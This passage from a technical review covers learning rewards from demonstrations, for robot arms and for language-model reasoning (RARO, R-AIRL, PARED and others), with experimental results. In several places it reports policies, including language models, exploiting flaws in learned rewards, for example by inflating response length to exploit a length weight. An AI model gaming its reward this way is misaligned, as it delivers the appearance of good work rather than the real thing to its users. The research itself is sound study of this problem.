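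Naranjo-Campos, Victores and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea within IRL in *Temporal Expert-Based Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a reward that scores later states of a demonstration above earlier ones, and the demonstrator's states above those of the current policy. In a simulated reaching task, the resulting policy performed about as well as GAIL's.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a general progress model on over a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people. Progress in a failed attempt is hard to label frame by frame, so most failures enter the training through comparisons. The network receives a failed and a successful attempt at the same instruction and learns to pick the successful one. Unlike T-REX, where comparisons train the reward directly, Robometer has separate outputs for comparison and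 progress, so the comparisons affect the progress score only through the layers that both outputs share.

Liang and colleagues also made artificial failures from successes. They played part of a video backwards and labelled its progress as falling, or paired a video with the wrong instruction and labelled its progress as zero. *RoboReward* (2026) changes the instructions of successful videos or cuts the videos short. Making failures this way takes almost no effort, but they may not look like real ones. For example, a reversed video of pouring doesn't look much like a spill.

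### Scores that keep rising after a mistake

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that good reward models need recordings of real bad behaviour. They tested three reward models on robot videos that people had already scored. When two robots attempted the same pick-and-place task, the models ranked the attempts the same way people did 72% to 77% of the time. For tool use, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one of their own videos, a robot had to lift a lid without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising, presumably because the rest of the motion looked like a success.

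One of the models, GVL, prompts a general vision-language model to estimate progress. Adding written descriptions of typical failures to the prompt barely helped, but adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, the model also needed scores for each moment of a failed attempt, and these improved accuracy by about 10%. The examples came from the tasks used in the test, so the gains may not carry over to other tasks.

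Cameras don't record force or touch, so one objection is that more videos of failures can't fix the problem. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged the same behaviour correctly without those signals. Another objection is that a model could estimate its own uncertainty, which would take less work than collecting failures. They reply that without failures it's very hard to calibrate how often a model rewards a failure by mistake. That seems right for calibration, but a crude measure of confidence can still be useful, as RARM, discussed below, shows.

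### Four ways to produce a failure

Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four sources of failure recordings on five tabletop tasks to see which kind is worth paying for. The sources are listed here from most to least expensive per recording.

| Source | How it works | Recordings per task |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm by hand | An operator moves the arm through a mistake, resets the objects and replays the motion on camera | 5 |
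| Robot attempts | A pretrained policy, π0, tries the task | 20 |
| Human video | A person makes deliberate mistakes with their own hands | 20 |
| Simulation | A program spoils a successful motion in a 3D copy of the scene | 30 |

The simulation program starts from one real success. It moves the object and shifts the arm's path to match, then makes one stage fail, for instance by leaving the gripper open, stopping halfway or letting go too early. It scores the result by adding 0.2 for each of about five milestones reached in order. A robot that touches, grasps and lifts a cup but drops it before lining it up gets 0.6. People scored the other three kinds of recording on the same scale.

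For each source, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Robometer, using the same successful robot demonstrations each time. They used a failed attempt's score as the progress label for its last frame only. Two attempts at the same task could also form a comparison if their scores differed by at least 0.2.

They then used each reward to improve π0 on a real arm. π0 generates movements by refining random noise. The RL method, DSRL, leaves π0 unchanged and trains a small policy to choose that noise. The reward combined Robometer's progress score, which guided the robot towards success, with a penalty of one point for every step until a person judged that the task had succeeded.

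Policies trained with the original Robometer succeeded 40% of the time, averaged over three tasks. Those trained with the four adapted rewards averaged between 60% and 73.3%, and using hand-guided failures gave the highest average. The original reward did the most harm in cup stacking, where π0's success rate fell from 45% before RL to 5% afterwards. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer gave the scene a progress score of about 0.5 before the robot had moved anything. In pouring, it gave a failed attempt 0.77 because the cup had moved in the right way, while a person gave the same attempt 0.4.

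This is good evidence that a few real or simulated failures can repair a reward, but weak evidence about which source is best. Each average covers 60 trials, so the gap between 60% and 73.3% is eight trials, which could easily be due to chance.

Adding more failures didn't always help. On a separate set of 250 scored attempts, adapting Robometer with ten robot attempts per task improved it about as much as using five hand-guided recordings, but using twenty attempts made it worse than no adaptation. Simulated failures also stopped helping after about ten per task, and at 25 to 30 the adapted model was worse than the original. Training ran longer on the larger datasets, so overtraining, rather than the data, could be the cause. Scores on this test set correlated only loosely with success on the robot (0.40 for the better of two measures, not statistically significant). Tien and colleagues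 similarly found that accuracy on comparisons didn't predict good policies.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also added failures to GVL's prompt and found almost no effect, whereas Tian and colleagues had found a clear one. The two studies used different language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues gave each attempt one score, while Tian and colleagues got their largest gains from scoring each moment.

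### Naming the mistake

A single score doesn't identify what went wrong. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, collected 124,354 simulated attempts at 85 tasks, of which 85,969 failed, and labelled part of the collection with 36 types of mistake, such as a slipping grip or the wrong object. Their model predicts progress $A$, success $S$ and the mistakes, and the reward after each short series of actions is

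$$r_k = A_k - A_{k-1} + d_k S_k - p_k - d_k q_k,$$

where $d_k$ is 1 at the end of the attempt and 0 before, $p_k$ is a penalty for mistakes and $q_k$ is a penalty for whatever remains undone at the end. If predicted progress rises from 0.4 to 0.5 while the robot pushes the wrong object, and the penalty is 0.15, the reward is −0.05 instead of +0.1.

Across five simulated tasks, policies trained on this reward succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 40.8% for the simulator's own success signal and 40.0% for a reward without the mistake penalties. The model that also predicted mistakes was slightly less accurate about progress than the one that didn't, so the improvement probably came from the penalties.

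Two related systems use failures differently. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains its progress predictions on pairs of moments from real failed attempts, with each pair labelled by whether progress rose or fell between them. *FIERCE* (2026) trains a compact policy using both a progress score and a prediction of whether a proposed action will lead to failure.

### Dream2Reward: learning what success looks like from one moment to the next

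In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train their reward without using failures. They argue that a demonstration records both the order of events and how the scene should change from each moment to the next. A cup dropped near the shelf may look as if the task is almost done, but the movement that put it there was wrong.

Their network takes the instruction and the last few images and predicts what the scene should look like half a second later if the task is going well. As in SAILOR, it predicts a compressed list of numbers instead of the image itself. Let $v$ be the predicted change in those numbers and $u$ the change that actually occurs. The reward is

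$$r = m\cos(u,v) - 0.3\,(1-m), \qquad m = \exp\!\Big(-\Big|\log\frac{\lVert u\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\Big|\Big).$$

The cosine measures whether the two changes have the same direction, and $m$ is simply the shorter length divided by the longer one.

| What happens | Cosine | $m$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost exactly the predicted change | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Right direction, but nearly stalled | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.18 |
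| Right direction, three times too far | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Moving backwards | −0.8 | 1 | −0.80 |

Zhang and colleagues trained the network on videos of people and robots, then tested it on 400 recordings from a real robot. The network scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 95% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer. This test is easier than it looks, because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from the robot's own policy. A score that only distinguished human control from robot control would reach about 93%.

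The experiments with policies are more convincing. For each of four tasks on a real robot, Zhang and colleagues cloned a policy from 50 demonstrations and let it make 50 further attempts. They scored all the recordings with Dream2Reward, trained a value estimate on the scores, and used it to steer the cloned policy. The success rate over 200 trials rose from 17% to 34.5%, compared with 28% when Robometer supplied the scores. The gain over cloning is large, but the lead over Robometer is only 13 successes and could be due to chance. The value estimate was trained on many failures, although the reward model was trained on none.

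The robot still succeeded far less often than its human demonstrators, whose demonstrations had all succeeded. The reward also discourages the robot from beating them by moving faster. If a robot made the right movement at twice the demonstrated speed, and this doubled the change $u$, the first reward in the table would fall from 0.90 to 0.30.

### Demo2Reward: using demonstrations to tune a prompt

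A general vision-language model can also judge success without further training, when given a video and asked whether the robot has completed the task. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found that such a model often answers yes too early, for example when the robot has only picked up a can that it should put in a bin, and RL exploits the mistake.

Their method, Demo2Reward, changes the wording of the task and leaves the model alone. They cut each of three to ten demonstrations into clips that start at the beginning and stop at different points. A person has marked when the task was complete, so the unfinished clips serve as examples of "not yet". A second vision-language model looks at the first one's wrong answers and proposes a new description of the task. The program keeps the new wording if it raises

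$$\text{share of unfinished clips judged correctly} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips judged correctly}.$$

In the can task, the original wording produced false rewards on 26.1% of unfinished clips and recognised every finished one, for a total of 0.749. The best new wording produced no false rewards but recognised only 68.8% of finished clips, for a total of 1.007. This trade is sensible for RL because a false reward can teach the wrong behaviour, while a missed success only slows learning. Some of the winning descriptions are wrong about the scene, including one that calls a blue stick red, apparently because that matches how the model perceives it.

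On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy trained with the tuned prompt matched one trained on true rewards. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than that of a policy trained with the untuned prompt. Like IRL, the method gets a reward from demonstrations, but most of the knowledge was already in the language model. Its negative examples all show successful attempts before they were finished, so the tuning doesn't test whether the model would wrongly classify a crooked lid as a success.

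### Going beyond the demonstrations

The demonstrations in these robot studies all succeeded, so the robot couldn't exceed their success rate, and the experiments didn't compare its speed with the demonstrator's. But two of the rewards worked in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures a robot's progress against a single demonstration. A network trained on ordinary videos compares the robot's last few frames with every short clip of the demonstration and finds the best match. The robot gets a reward of 1 only if the match is strong enough and lies further along the demonstration than any match already rewarded. Suppose the robot strongly matches the 30% mark, then weakly matches 60%, then drops the object and matches 20%, then strongly matches 40%. It earns rewards only at 30% and 40%. The threshold for a strong match comes from comparing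 the demonstration's clips with each other, so setting it requires no failed attempts.

Using this reward to steer π0, Yang and colleagues taught a two-armed robot to fold clothes. After 90 practice attempts, it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 2 before practice, 9 with Robometer's reward and 7 with only a success signal. In simulation, they also pushed the arm off course mid-task. A 10 cm push reduced RARM's success rate from 95.6% to 78.9%, and a 20 cm push reduced it to 48.2%. Robometer's fell from 48.8% to 34.7% and 23.7%. The policies trained with RARM recovered more often, and from positions the demonstration never visited. But after the 20 cm push, both kinds of policy kept about half of their original success rate, so most of RARM's lead comes from learning the task better in the first place.

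RARM works poorly on repetitive tasks, such as unscrewing a bulb, because each turn looks like the last. It may also fail when the camera or the scene changes a lot. Xu and colleagues designed their box-opening reward to be unaffected by such changes. An image-matching network finds the gripper and the relevant objects in the first frame, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. The reward depends only on these points, so colour, texture and background can't affect it directly.

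After the researchers turned the camera by almost 45 degrees and retrained the robot with the same reward, it opened the box in 15 of 20 trials. It also opened two unfamiliar boxes of different colours and sizes in 18 and 17 of 20 trials. With a progress model trained partly on the same demonstrations instead, the robot succeeded twice with the turned camera and never with the new boxes. These results are some of the best real-robot evidence that a learned reward can transfer, although the new boxes had the same kind of hinge and the tracker still had to find the right parts.

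## Training language models to reason from expert answers alone

A language model that answers a question follows a policy, just as a robot arm does. The state is the question plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. Experts have supplied huge numbers of demonstrations, such as the top-rated answers on question-and-answer websites, but they seldom wrote down the reasoning behind them.

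Models usually learn to reason through RL with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer, and gets a reward if the answer is right, so nobody has to supply examples of reasoning. This works for mathematics and programming, but no program can check an essay or a financial analysis. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced a method for such tasks, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), which learns a reward from expert answers alone and uses it to train the model's reasoning. In arithmetic puzzles, mathematics and poetry, models trained with RARO beat models trained by supervised fine-tuning on the same answers, but they didn't outperform the experts.

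### Why the missing reasoning is a problem

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the expert's answer $a$ to each question $q$. If the model writes reasoning $z$ before it answers, that probability is a sum over everything it might have written:

$$\pi(a\mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a,z\mid q).$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{10240}$ possible texts of 2,048 tokens, the usual limit in Cai and colleagues' experiments. Sampling a few of them often gives a poor estimate of the probability of the expert's answer. Suppose one line of reasoning in a thousand solves a puzzle and leads to the expert's answer 90% of the time, while the others never do. The true probability is 0.0009, but a batch of 16 samples will miss the useful reasoning 98% of the time, and the estimate will then be zero.

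Cai and colleagues tried two ways to avoid computing the sum on a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, for example, a correct answer is 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). In the first approach, they had the original model write an explanation for each expert answer, then fine-tuned it on the explanations and answers together. In the second, they rewarded the model's own reasoning according to how probable it made the expert's answer. The first approach solved 12.5% of new puzzles and the second solved 2.2%, compared with 2.0% for the original model. Fine-tuning on the expert answers alone solved 40.7%. They suspect that the original model, with only 1.5 billion parameters, was too weak to write useful explanations or give informative probabilities.

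### A gradient without the sum

RARO learns a reward $r_\phi(a,q)$ that depends on the question and the answer but not on the reasoning. RL then maximises this reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This is the penalty described earlier as a remedy for reward hacking, so the best policy $\pi^*$ is again the starting model reweighted by the exponentiated reward and normalised by a partition function $Z(q)$ for each question.

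The aim is to find the reward whose best policy makes the expert's answers as probable as possible. The log-probability of an expert answer is

$$\log \pi^*(a\mid q) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q) + \frac{r_\phi(a,q)}{\beta} - \log Z(q).$$

The intractable sum over reasoning is still there, inside $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid q)$. But the starting model doesn't depend on $\phi$, so the term disappears from the gradient. The derivative of $\log Z$ is an average over the policy's own answers, as in the maximum entropy model, which leaves

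$$\nabla_\phi L = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy answers}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(a,q)\big]\Big).$$

The first average comes from the dataset. For the second, the model reasons and answers as usual, and the reward update uses only the answer. Strictly, these answers should come from the best policy for the current reward, but RARO takes them from the current policy, a shortcut also used in guided cost learning.

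### A critic that reasons before it chooses

The reward comes from a critic, a language model that reads an answer, writes out its reasoning and labels the answer "expert" or "policy". In the simplest version, $r_\phi$ is the probability $p$ that the critic chooses "expert". The gradient raises $p$ for expert answers and lowers it for policy answers, so it makes the correct label more likely in both cases. Cai and colleagues show that this is exactly the gradient of an RL problem in which the critic receives a reward of 1 for each correct label. The same RL algorithm can therefore train both the critic and the policy, with the policy receiving a reward of 1 whenever the critic labels its answer "expert".

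This is close to GAIL and has a similar weakness. As the policy improves, the critic's accuracy falls to chance and the policy's reward becomes random. RARO therefore gives the critic two unlabeled answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy. The critic either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. On the mathematical tasks, a tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy a reward of 0.6.

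| Critic's chance of picking the expert's answer | Critic's better option | Critic's average reward | Policy's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Pick | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 60% | Pick | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 50% | Tie | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Allowing ties gives the policy in the last row a steady reward of 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1, from which it would learn nothing. When Cai and colleagues trained on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, the critic's rate of ties settled at about 70% of pairs.

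The critic and the policy are the same model with different prompts. This saves memory and lets one training batch mix answers and judgements. A training step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath than it did with a verifier. RARO also needs more steps, because its rewards help little until the critic has learned to judge.

Half of the critic's training pairs come from a replay buffer, which stores all the policy's past answers. If the critic trained only on recent answers, the policy could return to an old trick that the critic no longer penalised.

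Cai and colleagues removed each of these features in turn and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% | Steady improvement |
| Separate critic and policy models | 39.4% | |
| No ties | 38.6% | |
| Critic reads one answer at a time | 36.9% | The policy's reward became much noisier |
| Critic doesn't write out reasoning | 35.9% | The critic declared every pair a tie |
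| No replay buffer | 35.4% | The critic's reward swung widely, then it defaulted to ties |

Supervised fine-tuning scored 35.7%, so removing any one of the last three features eliminated most or all of RARO's advantage. Cai and colleagues call every drop significant, but each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the losses from using separate models and from removing ties could easily be due to chance.

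### Better than fine-tuning, but not better than the experts

The results below are accuracies on new problems, except in the last row. The score for poetry is how often GPT-5 chose the model's poem over a published poem on the same theme.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | Fine-tuning on answers | Best rival without a verifier | RARO | RL with a true verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
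| DeepMath | 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath | 3 billion | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath | 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

None of these results exceeds the demonstrations. The Countdown demonstrations came from GPT-5, and Cai and colleagues discarded the puzzles it couldn't solve, so the demonstrator's score is 100%. The expert answers in DeepMath are the reference solutions used for marking. In poetry, a model as good as the published poets would win half the time, and RARO won a quarter of the time. That is a big improvement on fine-tuning, but it depends on the preferences of a single AI judge, and performance fluctuated during training on the poems.

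RARO's objective is to make the experts' answers as probable as possible, so it isn't designed to outperform them. If the model wrote a recognisably better poem than the expert's, the critic would still be rewarded for picking the expert's.

The Countdown model did learn something that no demonstration showed. The expert answers were finished expressions, but the trained model tries a combination, works out the result, notes that it is too high and tries another. In one published example, it finds the solution on its twentieth attempt. The trained model's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% whatever the limit. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to learn for itself that checking and retrying helps. This supports the claim that a learned reward can teach recovery from mistakes.

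After training, the model can also use the critic to choose among 16 of its own answers to a new question, through a knockout tournament that needs no expert answer. This raised accuracy to 75.0% on Countdown, compared with 71.0% for the verifier-trained model in the corresponding test. On DeepMath, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. The gains on poetry were smaller. The 3-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 17.2% to 21.9%, and the largest model's stayed at 25.0%, although the average score GPT-5 gave its poems rose from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100.

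### Scoring the reasoning token by token

A reward for the final answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts adversarial IRL to assign a reward to each token of the reasoning. The method, R-AIRL, needs demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning, so it solves an easier problem than RARO.

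A classifier estimates the probability that each token belongs to a good solution, and adversarial IRL's formula turns this probability into the token's reward. Fanconi and colleagues count the model's own solutions as good whenever they reach the same final answer as the expert, to keep the classifier from relying on differences in writing style between the expert and the model. Their bad examples include the model's other solutions and expert solutions they corrupted, for instance by changing a number.

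R-AIRL was tested with rewards on every token, on every fifteenth token and on the last token only. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one 7-billion-parameter model reached accuracies of 38.4%, 78.8% and 85.8% respectively, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning on the expert's reasoning. More frequent rewards were less stable because the policy could exploit the classifier's mistakes on individual tokens. With the best of the three versions chosen each time, R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of three models and three datasets. RL with a true verifier did better in all nine.

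R-AIRL compares the model's answer with the expert's. For a mathematics problem with a single correct answer, this is much the same as verifying the answer, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as working without a verifier. In a test on a smaller model, accuracy was 56% with the comparison and 31% without it. The comparison would be hard to apply to poems, because two good poems rarely match.

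The token rewards worked better for locating errors than for training. Fanconi and colleagues planted one error in each of a set of correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best model, the drop came within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, compared with 56% expected by chance. They also used rewards learned on one dataset to choose among 16 answers to each question from another. Accuracy rose in every combination they tried, by 1.9 to 13.0 percentage points. This is useful evidence of transfer, although choosing among existing answers applies much less optimization pressure to a reward than RL does.

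### Rewards that a person can read

It is hard to tell what a neural critic rewards, even when it generates an explanation. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) returned to hand-chosen features. Their method, PARED, represents each response with eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model. A logistic classifier learns to separate expert responses from the policy's using these features, their squares and their products, and its 44 weights define the reward.

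The demonstrations were 4,000 responses written by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. Another language model compared the trained models' responses with those of the original 3-billion-parameter model. The model fine-tuned on the demonstrations won 79.0% of the decided comparisons, and adding RL with PARED raised this to 85.8%. Applying RL directly to the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after fine-tuning instead lowered the win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%. The classifier had evidently learned something about how to combine the features. With a second model, though, RL on the direct scores did better than PARED.

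Being able to read the weights helped explain a failure. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the reward before RL, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The frozen classifier gave length a positive weight, and the policy exploited it. Updating the classifier on the policy's recent responses kept the average near 648 tokens. The table shows win rates for the fine-tuned model after RL:

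| Features | Frozen reward | Updated reward |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Deleting one feature, length, worked almost as well as updating the reward throughout training. This was possible only because length had its own identifiable weights.

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, make the reward even easier to read by having a language model write it as a Python program. The language model drafts several programs from demonstrations and examples of random behaviour. A search keeps the programs that best distinguish the demonstrations from the random behaviour, using the same classification objective as adversarial IRL. The language model then revises these programs using the states they score wrongly.

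Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on grid worlds with written instructions, simulated robots and an Android phone, but not on written reasoning. In the grid worlds, a single program covering many tasks led to 92% success using eight demonstrations per task, compared with 31% for GAIL using 2,000 per task and 95% for the true reward. On the simulated humanoid, GRACE scored about 5,900 at best, below GAIL's 6,521 with 200 demonstrations. They suggest that the language model had trouble interpreting the long lists of numbers describing the humanoid's state.

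### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that nobody needs to train a separate reward, because supervised fine-tuning already learns one. They start from IQ-Learn, which trains a single function $Q$ that defines both a policy and a reward. For text there is no randomness in the dynamics, since choosing a token simply adds it to the text. Without discounting or a penalty on large rewards, IQ-Learn's objective for an expert answer is the total implied reward minus the value of the starting state:

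$$\sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big] - V(s_0) = \sum_t \big[Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big] = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The first step regroups the values, using the fact that a finished answer has a value of 0. The second applies the definition of IQ-Learn's policy. The result is the supervised fine-tuning objective, so a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities are a reward for each token, up to shaping.

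Used directly, this reward favours short answers, because log-probabilities are never positive and every extra token tends to lower the total. Li and colleagues subtract the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{final}}(a\mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{halfway}}(a\mid s).$$

If RL then maximises this reward with a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the fine-tuned model, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by the factor by which it grew in the second half of fine-tuning, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose there are three possible answers:

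| Answer | Halfway model | Fine-tuned model | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

RL pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already taking it. Across four models and three sets of instructions, GPT-4o chose the RL-trained model's answers over the fine-tuned model's 55% to 67% of the time. Without the subtraction, the rate was only 40% to 51%.

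In *Self-Rewarding PPO*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of reward but subtract the log-probabilities of the model before any fine-tuning. They also run RL on extra questions for which they have no expert answers. The average score of one 7-billion-parameter model over four benchmarks rose from 30.0 to 32.4, whereas three times as much fine-tuning lowered it to 24.2. RL on this reward exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning, but these results show that it isn't equivalent to more fine-tuning. A second model's accuracy at following instructions rose from 28% to 41%, but its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 26% to 18% when it wrote out its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues warn that the reward generalises poorly if the original model is weak or the fine-tuning overfits.

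### Where the improvement could come from

A reward learned from demonstrations and a policy trained on that reward are both derived from the demonstrations, so neither can contain more information about the task than the demonstrations do, unless some comes from elsewhere. A robot gets extra information from practice by observing how objects respond to its actions. A language model learns nothing comparable from practice, because each action only adds a token to the text. It is therefore puzzling that learning a reward first should work better than fitting a policy directly to the same answers.

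Some of these methods use information beyond the expert answers. PARED uses helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a larger language model. Zhang and colleagues use extra questions without answers, which still show what users ask. GRACE uses a language model's ability to write programs. RARO's critic starts from a pretrained model that can already judge answers to some extent. Before any training on DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy from 44.2% to 50.8% by running the tournament on its own answers. Fine-tuning on expert answers uses the model's ability to write answers but not its ability to compare them.

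Another part of the explanation is computational. The expert answers contain evidence about which reasoning works, but likelihood training can't extract it because that would require summing over all possible reasoning. RL can extract it by trying out reasoning and reinforcing whatever leads to answers like the expert's. This would explain why the Countdown model benefits from more tokens and the fine-tuned one doesn't. It can't explain every case, however, because PARED and the method of Li and colleagues also improved on fine-tuning when there was no missing reasoning to recover.

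### Is judging easier to learn than producing?

In 2025 Swamy, Choudhury and three colleagues proposed a more general explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. For some tasks, the rule for judging an answer is much simpler than the policy for producing one, so a learner needs fewer examples to learn the rule. A learner that fits a simple rule first only has to consider policies that are optimal under some simple rule, while fitting a policy directly to the same demonstrations means choosing from a much larger set.

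Countdown answers are much easier to check than to find. Four numbers can form up to 7,680 expressions (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets), but checking one takes three calculations. In DeepMath, checking an answer often means solving the problem from scratch. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RARO closed 81% of the gap between fine-tuning and training with a true verifier on Countdown, but only 37% on DeepMath. This is the direction we would expect if RARO works better on tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find.

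It also predicts little or no gain where judging is as hard as producing, yet RARO gained on DeepMath at every model size and closed 64% of the gap with the largest model. This is possibly because the critic only has to choose between two answers, and substituting both into an equation can be much easier than solving it. The two tasks differ in many other ways, including how well the original model did on them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

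A more serious difficulty is that these critics learn to recognise the expert, which can be easy even when judging quality is hard, so a simple critic may reward the wrong thing. The R-AIRL classifier trained without answer matching relied partly on formatting, and the policy trained against it did badly. PARED's classifiers ranked an expert response above another model's response 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when they chose the best of 16 responses from that other model, their choice beat a random one only 58% of the time. Using RARO's critic to choose among poems in the tournament also improved them only slightly, although training against it had improved them greatly.

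Sapora and colleagues start from a similar idea, that a reward is often far simpler to express than the policy that maximises it. GRACE's success with eight demonstrations is consistent with this, but its language model also had relevant knowledge that GAIL lacked, so either could explain the result.

A direct test would make judging harder while leaving the task of answering unchanged. The closest experiment so far is the version of RARO whose critic couldn't write out its reasoning. The policy still could, but accuracy on DeepMath fell to 35.9%, about the same as fine-tuning, so RARO's gain over fine-tuning depended on a competent critic. This doesn't show that judging was easier to learn than answering, because the critic needed written reasoning too, and the same model did both.
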